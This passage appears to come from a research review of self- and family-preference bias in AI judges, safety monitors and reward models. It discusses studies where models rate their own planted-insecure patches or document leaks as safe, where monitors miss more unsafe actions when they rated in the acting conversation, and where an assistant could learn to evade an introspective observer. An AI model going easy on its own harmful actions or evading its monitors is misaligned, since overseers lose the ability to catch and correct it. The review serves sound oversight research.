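Some of this may also arise because a strong model's wrong answer is more convincing than the substitute's, so even an unbiased judge would be fooled by it more often. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, the excess was still about 8 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning behind the answers could still have differed in quality, but matching the wrong answers makes the comparison much fairer.

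Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others, particularly in the Qwen family. Awuni and colleagues cite *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) among recent work finding that reliability depends on the judge, the prompt and the method used to control bias.

This research tests whether judges favour their own answers, but one of its checks also gives some evidence about relatives. Some of the substitute answers came from the judge's family. If judges strongly favoured relatives, those substitutes would have done well, and removing them would have made the judge's preference for itself look larger. Their removal raised the average excess by only about 0.3 points. That suggests any family preference was small in these experiments, although relatives supplied only some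 of the substitutes and an average can hide differences between judges.

### Scores from people

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, relied more heavily on human judgment. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained people scored each answer for qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the same nine models acted as judges. The study then estimated how far each judge's scores departed from what the human scores would predict:

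judge's score = baseline + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + error

Each judge has its own baseline, which accounts for how generous it is, and its own slope, which accounts for how closely it follows the human scores. A judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad will have a slope near zero, which helps with the problem that makes Yi's lift hard to interpret. The family term covers only answers from the judge's relatives, so the judge's own answers can't inflate the result.

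GPT and Claude judges gave their relatives higher scores than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly for adding material that the prompt did not support. The effects were small, with self-preference at roughly 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored so closely that a shift of that size could affect their ranking.

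The human scores are the study's main strength, but if people and judges differ in another preference, such as for long answers, the analysis could wrongly count that difference as favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length and found almost no change. Replacing the human scores with scores from unrelated models also gave similar results.

### Checklists and computer-checked answers

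Some developers try to limit a judge's discretion by giving it a checklist of yes-or-no criteria instead of asking for an overall score. Pombal and colleagues tested whether this prevents favouritism, using 12 judges from five families. In two of their three tests, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a program could determine the right verdict. IFEval contains simple instructions such as avoiding commas, while in LiveCodeBench the judge had to predict whether a piece of code would pass particular tests.

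They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and measured how often the judge passed it anyway:

family ratio = rate of false passes for relatives / rate of false passes for unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism, and relatives' answers exclude the judge's own. On IFEval the ratios were mostly close to 1. On LiveCodeBench they were about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.9 for GPT-5. Gemma 3 12B had a ratio of 0.94, so it was slightly harsher on its relatives.

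GPT-5's ratio looks so large partly because GPT-5 judged accurately. It got 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts right, so it must have wrongly passed few of the unrelated models' failures, and dividing by a small rate gives a large ratio. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 0.5% of unrelated models' failures and 6% of its relative's would have a ratio of 12, but a difference of only 5.5 percentage points. A less accurate judge with rates of 40% and 45.5% would have the same difference but a ratio of only 1.14.

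GPT-5 also had just one relative in the study, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B. Models that code well tend to make subtle mistakes, which may be harder for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio for its own code fell from 20.2 to between 7 and 15 in the three difficulty bands that had cases to compare. GPT-oss-120B's ratio for its own code fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest band. Difficulty therefore explains some of the apparent self-preference and probably some of the family preference.

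The third test, HealthBench, uses human-written criteria for medical conversations. The family ratio was 1.37 for GPT-5, about 0.9 for the Claude judges, and between 0.7 and 0.8 for the Llama judges. The "correct" verdict was a majority vote of five AI judges, one from each family, so these figures measure how far a judge departed from the panel, not whether a doctor would have agreed with that judge.

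### Ranking medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested much newer models, two from each of four families: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two Gemini models and two Qwen models. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one.

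Every judge placed its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 positions. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

The study reports a difference of 1.27 positions between how a family's two judges ranked the family's two answers and how the other six judges ranked them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this figure includes judges ranking their own answers, and say their analysis can't separate family preference from self-preference.

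The two averages nevertheless allow a rough estimate, provided that the study gave every judge and answer equal weight. Let s be the advantage an answer gets from the model that wrote it, and r the advantage it gets from the other judge in the family, both measured against the six outside judges. The family figure is the average of the two. The self-preference figure compares the author with all seven other judges, one of which is the relative, so it is slightly smaller than s:

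(s + r) / 2 = 1.27

s − r / 7 = 1.22

Solving these gives s ≈ 1.39 and r ≈ 1.16, so on average a judge moved its relative's answer up by more than one place in a list of eight, almost as much as it favoured its own. This average could come mainly from one or two families, and the published figures don't show which.

Hiding who wrote each answer did not prevent the bias. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as their style or choice of evidence. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

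The relatives may have been right and the outsiders wrong. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so the only standard was the opinion of the other judges. Weak families are again a problem, because a judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, which would look like favouritism if its answers deserved to come near the bottom. The small Qwen model's lift of 0.32 positions is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, but Sol's lift is much too large to be explained by random ranking.

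### Smaller studies and null results

*CAREBench* (2026), which measures how language models handle risks to children, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were more lenient when judging models from their own families. The judges were modestly less likely to call a relative's response unacceptable, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. This small bias could matter more in a safety test than on a leaderboard, because it hides failures.

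Researchers also see family preference in models that handle images as well as text. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found self-preference in every judge they tested. Among Qwen-based models, nine of 12 pairings also showed a preference for the relative. If each pairing were an independent coin toss, nine or more would show that preference about 7% of the time, so the evidence for family preference is suggestive but not strong.

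A judge is sometimes harsher on its relative than other judges are. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three large judges to assess feedback written by smaller models, and compared judges on the same candidate, as Awuni and colleagues did. The Gemma judge gave its relative a win rate 3.80 points higher than the other judges did, and the Llama judge 2.63 points higher, but the Qwen judge gave its relative a win rate 2.78 points lower. The Qwen judge in Awuni's study clearly favoured its family, so a single figure for "Qwen judges" would be misleading.

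*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found no sign of favouritism. Its judges had to pick target texts out of line-ups, and a Qwen model had written the texts. A much larger Qwen judge did about as well as a DeepSeek judge, scoring 0.840 against 0.857 on one task. A judge with the same weights as the writer did no better than DeepSeek on any task, and often did worse. This is good evidence that favouritism did not distort those results, but weaker evidence that the Qwen judges had no bias, because the judge with the same weights was a small 7B model whose lack of skill could have cancelled out a modest preference.

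*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* also tested self-preference, which was positive in five of six judges and averaged 0.38 points on a scale of 1 to 10. The panel was too small to estimate a separate effect for model families.

Here are the main results side by side:

| Study | Judges and task | Check on quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | 4 open-weight families, general prompts | Other judges, plus a human check | Relatives gained 6.7 points |
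| Roytburg and colleagues | 16 models, 9 datasets | Another model's equally poor answer | About half of self-preference findings survived |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | 9 models, questions and summaries | Human scores | GPT and Claude judges favoured relatives; Llama and Mistral judges did not |
| Pombal and colleagues | 12 models, code | Computer tests | Family ratios from 0.94 to 11.9 |
| Pombal and colleagues | 12 models, medical conversations | Vote of five AI judges | Family ratios from 0.72 to 1.37 |
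| Ansari and colleagues | 8 models, medical questions | Other judges | Family gained 1.27 positions out of 8, counting judges' own answers |
| *CAREBench* | 3 models, child safety | Other judges | Modest leniency towards relatives |
| Koyama and colleagues | Image-and-text models | Other judges' scores | 9 of 12 Qwen pairings favoured the relative |
| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* | 3 large judges, feedback on stories | Other judges | Gains of 3.8 and 2.6 points; loss of 2.8 |
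| *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* | 2 Qwen judges, picking out texts | Known answers | No gain |

### Why the results differ

Favouritism depends on whether the judge itself can check the answer, not just on whether a correct answer exists. On IFEval, where a judge can easily check requirements such as whether a text contains a comma, the family ratios were close to 1. They were much higher on LiveCodeBench, which also has objectively correct answers, but where the judge had to predict them without running the code.

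The same judge can favour itself on one task and not on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.7 times as often as those of unrelated models on LiveCodeBench, but 0.9 times as often on HealthBench. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* found its self-preference to be near zero. Finding no bias on one kind of task is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge on another.

A more competent judge is not necessarily more impartial. Weak judges make many mistakes, which a study without a good control can count as favouritism. Strong judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them seems to favour related models. In Pombal's IFEval test, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason raised its accuracy from 84% to about 92%, but its family ratio also rose, from 1.10 to between 1.40 and 1.53. The judge may not have become more lenient towards relatives in absolute terms,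 since the ratio also rises if errors about unrelated models fall faster.

A judge can even appear to favour itself by one measure and underrate itself by another. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen because a strict judge may give every answer low marks and still place its own near the top. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but that figure overstates its bias because outside judges also ranked it first by a wide margin. By the fairer measure, which compares its ranking with theirs, its bias was 0.97 positions.

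Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they assessed each one separately. Averages over many families can hide real effects, because one judge's leniency toward its relatives may cancel out another's harshness.

Finally, a study that compares judges with one another can detect only the biases they don't share. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, examined answers to everyday questions in Indian languages, each scored by three people and five AI judges. In scores for how natural the language was, pairs of AI judges had an average correlation of 0.356, almost the same as pairs of people (0.357), but the correlation between an AI judge and a person was only 0.207. On whether an answer met the requirements of the task, which is easier to verify, the correlation between an AI judge and a person rose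 to 0.418, compared with 0.474 between people.

In subjective work, the outside judges may agree because they share preferences that people don't have. A related judge that disagrees with them could be biased, or it could be closer to what people want. If all the judges overrate the same kind of answer, the measured same-family lift could be zero even though every score is too high.

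## Monitors that check their own model or family

A judge model that favours a relative may put a leaderboard in the wrong order, but a monitor that does so may let a harmful action go ahead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes false alarms, when a monitor flags something safe, from missed detections, when it fails to flag something unsafe. A developer who lowers the suspicion score needed to raise an alarm will catch more unsafe actions but also interrupt more safe ones.

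The number of alarms people can check limits how low the threshold can go. Suppose a developer's agents take 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of them safe, and its staff can check 1,000 alarms. The developer then has to set the threshold to flag about 1% of safe actions, and every bad action that scores below it gets through. The useful measure of a monitor's bias is therefore how many more bad actions it misses when it watches its own model, at the same rate of false alarms.

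A change in a monitor's average score can be misleading because it doesn't show whether the monitor can still tell bad actions from good ones. If the monitor rates everything its own model does as one point safer, the developer can fully correct for this by moving the threshold one point. But if it rates only the bad actions as safer, their scores overlap with those of the good actions, and no threshold will separate the two. A uniform shift still does harm if the developer set the threshold using another model's actions and didn't notice the shift.

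### The same action, shown in different places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate an action more leniently when it appears as their own. Each model rated actions in three formats. In the "fresh context" format, the action was in the user's first message. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared earlier in the conversation as something the model had done, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

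In the main tasks, the models wrote patches for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the projects' own tests to see which patches worked. In another version, they planted comments in the code with instructions to write something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those instructions, then asked it how risky the patch was and whether to approve it. The computer-use tasks included 200 scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. They also included a simulated office where the model could leak confidential documents.

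For the correctness ratings, Khullar and colleagues report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests a better rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as GPT-5's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. GPT-5 thus put 1 in 100 pairs in the wrong order in the first setting, 8 in the second and 11 in the third.

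AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it doesn't directly give the misses at a fixed rate of false alarms. A rough conversion is possible if the ratings of good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width:

misses = Φ(z − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The value of z is 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 2.33 for 1%.

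| Format | AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms | Misses at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 5% | 17% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 37% | 63% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 46% | 72% |

Real ratings on a scale of 0 to 10 won't follow such neat curves, so the last two columns are only an illustration. But they show why a fall of 0.07 or 0.10 is much worse for a monitor than it sounds. Moving the threshold wouldn't undo the fall, because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones.

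The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high. A commenter on the team's forum post, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, noticed that nearly all the other models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings were very informative. The drop between formats is probably more trustworthy than the exact figures.

In one of the code settings, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a planted flaw when the patch was presented as its own. The approval rate could have risen from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, and a company relying on the monitor would face a much greater risk in the second case.

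In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on the bias. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers forced them to click it.

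### Being told and being there

For a disqualification rule, the most important result is that the bias depends more on where the patch appears than on who is said to have written it. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and varied only whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model, or to nobody. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Ratings of risk fell much further when the patch was in the model's own conversation with no stated author.

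The bias was also strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, presented as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This rules out the possibility that the wording of the follow-up question makes any model more generous. Developers often test a monitor on stored actions from other models, which can miss this bias. Such a test would have given an AUROC of 0.99 for a setup that scored 0.89 in use.

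According to results the team posted in a forum reply, models working in a fresh context were little more lenient towards their own work than towards other models' work. So a copy with identical weights was a reasonably fair monitor when it read the action in a new conversation, while the model that had just acted was a poor one. A rule based only on lineage would treat both the same way.

Nobody yet knows why the conversation matters so much. Khullar and colleagues compare it to the way people defend choices they have already made, but they didn't test the mechanism. Asking within the same conversation is risky, but developers have a practical reason to do it, because a follow-up question reuses the computation the model has already done. Methods that train models to confess their misbehaviour also involve questioning them within the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying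 the transcript into a new conversation and asking there.

Labels do sometimes bias judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With labels, all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as coming from "another language model". The gap averaged about 0.4 points and was the same whether the label was true or false.

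The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A gap of 0.4 on a scale whose top and bottom are six points apart is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5%. Chae and colleagues also chose a matter of taste, where a judge has little else to go on. Hiding the author's name is easy and removes a small bias, but it can't help when the monitor runs in the same conversation where the action took place.

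Khullar's tasks were short and simple, and included few cases of a model doing something seriously harmful without being set up to do it. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Whether the same bias appears after a current agent has worked for hours is still unknown. This matters because monitors are most needed in long sessions.

### Safety ratings of relatives

A monitor from the same family but with different weights never took the action itself, so Khullar's main result doesn't apply to it directly. The closest evidence is from *CAREBench*, which found that judge models rating the safety of other models' behaviour after the fact were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

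*AURA-Eval* (2026) found no clear effect from having a judge label the actions of a model from the same developer. Its three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, labelled records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. For each of four models that shared a developer with one of the judges, the researchers took 250 records, replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and repeated the labelling. The share of records labelled safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, and none of the four changes was distinguishable from zero.

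That is reassuring, but a small change in the overall rate can hide a larger change in misses. If 20% of an agent's records are unsafe, a rise of 2 points in the share labelled safe could mean that another one in ten of the unsafe records was labelled safe. Replacing one judge out of three is also a weaker test than replacing a monitor that works alone.

*aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of the psychological safety of chatbots, reports that Gemini had a large bias toward its own replies. Gemini gave them an average score of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave them 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude each scored their own replies about 0.12 lower than the other judges did, which the study describes as mild self-criticism.

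These raw gaps mix favouritism with each judge's usual strictness. Gemini was the most lenient judge overall, averaging 4.56 against 3.86 for the other two, so about 0.7 of its 0.99-point gap could be leniency towards everyone. Claude was normally about 0.64 points harsher than the others but only 0.12 harsher on its own replies, so it favoured itself by roughly half a point. After this correction, Claude looks more biased than Gemini. The correction is crude because judges have less room to disagree about very good replies. It still matters for monitors, because a developer can offset general leniency by moving the threshold, but not leniency towards one model.

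### What a related monitor might know

There is also a serious argument for choosing a related monitor. A model's answer depends on internal activity that its transcript may not reveal, and a monitor with the same weights might be able to use that activity. Researchers call this privileged access.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the best evidence for it. The researchers added an "observer" role to the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, which answers questions about what the assistant has done or will do. They trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check against the assistant's actual behaviour, while keeping the assistant close to its original state. The observer uses the assistant's own weights to read the conversation, so it has access to the computation behind each of the assistant's answers. The researchers then tested whether it could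 detect behaviours it had not been trained to detect, including flattery, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks.

| Monitor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer with the same weights | 0.907 |
| Same training, but given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Assistant asked a follow-up question, without special training | 0.776 |
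| Two larger outside models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The models in the bottom row learned from the same examples but did worse than an outside model with no such training. Something besides the lack of shared weights must have hurt their scores, so the gap exaggerates the value of being related. The fairer comparison is between 0.907 and 0.828. That advantage nearly disappeared when the monitors reasoned before giving a probability, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the outside model GLM-5.3 scoring 0.822. The study covers one model, and its cheating test had only 40 examples.

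The untrained assistant did worse than the outsider, which fits Khullar's findings about follow-up questions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also suggests that access helps little without training. The researchers altered models' internal activity and asked the models about it. Untrained models answered no better than chance, although a simple statistical probe read the change in two of them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

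Training an observer also made the assistant easier for every other method to monitor, and the score for the untrained follow-up question rose from 0.776 to 0.892. But if training one role changes the other, a fault in the assistant could spread to the observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might then learn to evade the observer.

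In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the advantage depends on access to the original computation, using four Qwen and Gemma models. Each model judged a moral dilemma after a user had hinted at an answer, and a monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of added weights that switched on only after the model had answered. Some monitors worked from the original conversation, and others from a copy that changed the computation, for example by pasting the whole exchange into one user message.

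For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original conversation and 0.95 with the pasted copy. Across all models and tasks, the original beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. The advantage was larger on difficult cases, where rewording the dilemma changed whether the hint had made a difference. Oldfield and colleagues also cite recent studies in which access to a model's internal activity gave no consistent advantage over reading the text.

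All of these monitors shared the target's weights, so the experiment can't show whether an unrelated monitor would have done as well. It does suggest that a related monitor loses very little performance when moved to a fresh context. In Khullar's code test, leaving the monitor in the original conversation reduced performance by 0.07 to 0.10. The tasks and monitors differ, but on this evidence a developer who wants a related monitor has little reason to leave it inside the agent's conversation.

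*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* adds a control in which shared weights brought no benefit at all. One program translated the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B into English, and a monitor used this text to pick a true description of the conversation from a line-up of slightly altered ones. The study scored each monitor by how much the text helped:

gain = (score with the right text − score with another conversation's text) / (1 − score with another conversation's text)

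A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B gained 11.2% on the original descriptions and 7.9% on reworded ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model, gained 12.0% and 12.5%.

This test measured reading and included no harmful actions to catch. The Qwen copy's small size may have limited its performance, and it saw only the English text. In another part of the study, a probe could partly detect from the model's internal activity whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but none of the 465 English explanations mentioned a hint. Most monitors in use today read text, and a related monitor that reads the same text as everyone else has no privileged access.

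### Mistakes that both models make

Related monitors are also a concern because they can share the agent's errors, which a fresh context doesn't fix. If a gap in an agent's knowledge leads it to write code with an unsafe function, a monitor with the same gap will approve the code even in a new conversation.

A little arithmetic shows how much it could matter. Suppose the agent and the monitor each misjudge whether an action is safe 10% of the time, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. When the agent is wrong, the chance that the monitor is wrong too is:

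0.1 + 0.9 × ρ

If the monitor's errors are independent of the agent's, it misses 10% of the agent's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it misses 37%, and at 0.5 it misses 55%. A test on randomly chosen actions would show a 10% error rate for the monitor in all three cases.

Closely related models can make very similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision with Llama 3.1 70B, the text-only model that the vision model appears to be based on. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. That figure excludes questions only one of them got wrong, which are the ones where a second model would help. It also comes from exam questions, and checking actions is a different task.

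Khullar's results offer some contrary evidence. In a fresh context, GPT-5 could tell its failing patches from its working ones almost perfectly, so finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. It is unclear how far this extends to subtler faults than those in the benchmark.

Choosing a monitor from another company may also help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The study suggests overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning as possible causes.

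But those correlations overstate the models' shared blind spots. In the study, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would make identical errors, with a correlation of 1, even if the events were coin tosses. A better test for monitors would be to run a related and an unrelated monitor on the same known bad actions, at the same false-alarm rate, and count how many of the related monitor's misses the unrelated one catches.

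## Reward models built from the same base as the model they train

A reward model helps shape the model being trained, called the policy, whereas a monitor checks what a finished model does. Researchers usually build the reward model from a close relative of the policy, often an earlier copy of it. A rule that disqualified every related evaluator would therefore forbid the normal way of training a language model.

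### Why the two usually share a base

A reward model gets its ability to understand what it scores from the language model it is built on, and other abilities carry over too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models and tested whether they could pick the one right answer out of four. Their best reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model that is strong at mathematics, got 71.6% of the mathematics questions right. One based on a Llama model ten times the size got 69.9%.

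Developers normally build a first reward model from a language model that they have fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The policy, the model that the reward model helps train, commonly starts from the same language model. This is convenient because both then use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into the tokens a model reads. Malik and colleagues avoided pairing models with different tokenizers because such pairs are complicated to set up.

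### One step from answer to update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a common training method called GRPO. In each step, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and an evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 9. The method then compares each score with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

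The update makes an answer's tokens slightly more probable if its advantage is positive and slightly less probable if its advantage is negative. Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a full run used more than a million scores.

Suppose the policy writes four answers, which the reward model scores 4, 5, 5 and 6. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the reward model adds a point to every answer because it favours the family's style, the scores become 5, 6, 6 and 7, and the advantages stay the same. But if the reward model adds a point only to the second answer, because it praises freedom, that answer's advantage rises from 0 to 0.90, and the update reinforces whatever the policy did there.

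If a reward model favours all of a related model's answers equally, the bias cancels out in this kind of training, because every answer in the group comes from that model. The same bias would distort a leaderboard. A reward model does harm in training when it favours answers with particular content.

Reward models somewhat favor answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight models to 977 prompts. The reward models built from each base ranked answers from that base, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than the other reward models did. This could matter when a developer uses a reward model to select training examples from several models' answers.

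### Freedom and love

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the more harmful kind of leaning. They asked ten highly ranked reward models, six based on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model scores answers instead of writing them, so the researchers gave it one word at a time and ranked the words by score. Half of the 54 versions of the question asked about the worst thing instead of the best.

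The words came from a dictionary psychologists compiled for two broad groups of values. "Agency" covers individual achievement, with words like success and skills, and "communion" covers relationships, with words like love and friends. The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just how familiar the words are.

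The two families' average rankings were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings follow bell curves, a random ranking from the family with the higher average would exceed a random ranking from the other about 61% of the time. Both families ranked communion words highly, with an average of 5 in Gemma's top 10 and 3.67 in Llama's, but Llama's top 10 also included an average of 2.33 agency words, while Gemma's had none.

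The difference seems to come from the base models, because Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that pretrained Llama and Gemma assign to these words. They also compared chat models from the two families in 21 pairings, using models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

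To test whether more training removes the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, the researchers trained reward models from small versions of both bases, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. They estimate that offsetting the difference between these two bases takes about 100,000 pairs or more. But a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after about that many pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

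A shared base could make such a leaning count twice. Developers often penalise a policy for drifting from its starting point, and Christian and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of such training. For two possible answers, it comes to:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

β sets the weight of the scores relative to the penalty. Suppose a policy starts out twice as likely to say "freedom" as "love". A neutral reward model leaves the odds at 2 to 1. If a reward model from the same base scores "freedom" higher, and β times the score gap is 0.4, the odds rise to about 3 to 1. If a reward model scores "love" higher by the same amount, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1.

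Christian and colleagues did not train any policies with these reward models, so nobody knows how much of the difference would reach a finished model. They also used only questions with one-word answers, and neither family's leaning is plainly wrong. But a reward model is supposed to represent what people prefer, and part of what it rewards depends on which base model its developer chose.

### A reward model from another branch

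Malik and colleagues found a reason to take the reward model from the same base, although the results above seem to favour a different one. They first tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection, where a model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. The reward models' scores on the team's benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked.

They then used 17 reward models to train copies of one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

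| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

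The three reward models built on Llama Instruct, Meta's chat model, scored best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection. Yet they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while decent reward models built on Tulu improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. Among these Tulu-based models, the benchmark score hardly mattered, since the one that scored 49.8 trained the policy as well as those that scored nearly 70.

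The "different" reward models were still closely related to the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct were both built from the Llama 3.1 base model, and every reward model in the experiment used the same tokenizer as the policy. We therefore can't infer from this result how a reward model based on Qwen or Gemma would have done.

The number of steps between models on the family tree would not have predicted the result either. Some of the successful reward models were built from Tulu RL, which descends from the policy's starting point through one intermediate version, so they are three steps from the policy. The reward models built from Llama Instruct are also three steps away: one up to the shared base, one down to Llama Instruct, and one to the reward model.

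Malik and colleagues did not establish why the branch mattered. The cause may be a mismatch of scale. PPO, the training method they used, also penalises drift, and a reward model whose scores vary little would do less to offset that penalty. They reran the Llama-based reward models with a penalty about a third smaller and the gap remained, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The finding is a good reason for developers to test a reward model in a training run before relying on it, but it comes from three mismatched reward models and a single policy, which is weak evidence for a general law about lineage.

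Later work supports the finding about benchmarks more clearly than the one about lineage. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7B policy with reward models of several sizes and found that how easily the policy could exploit a reward model mattered more than that model's score on the original RewardBench. A higher score did not necessarily produce a better policy.

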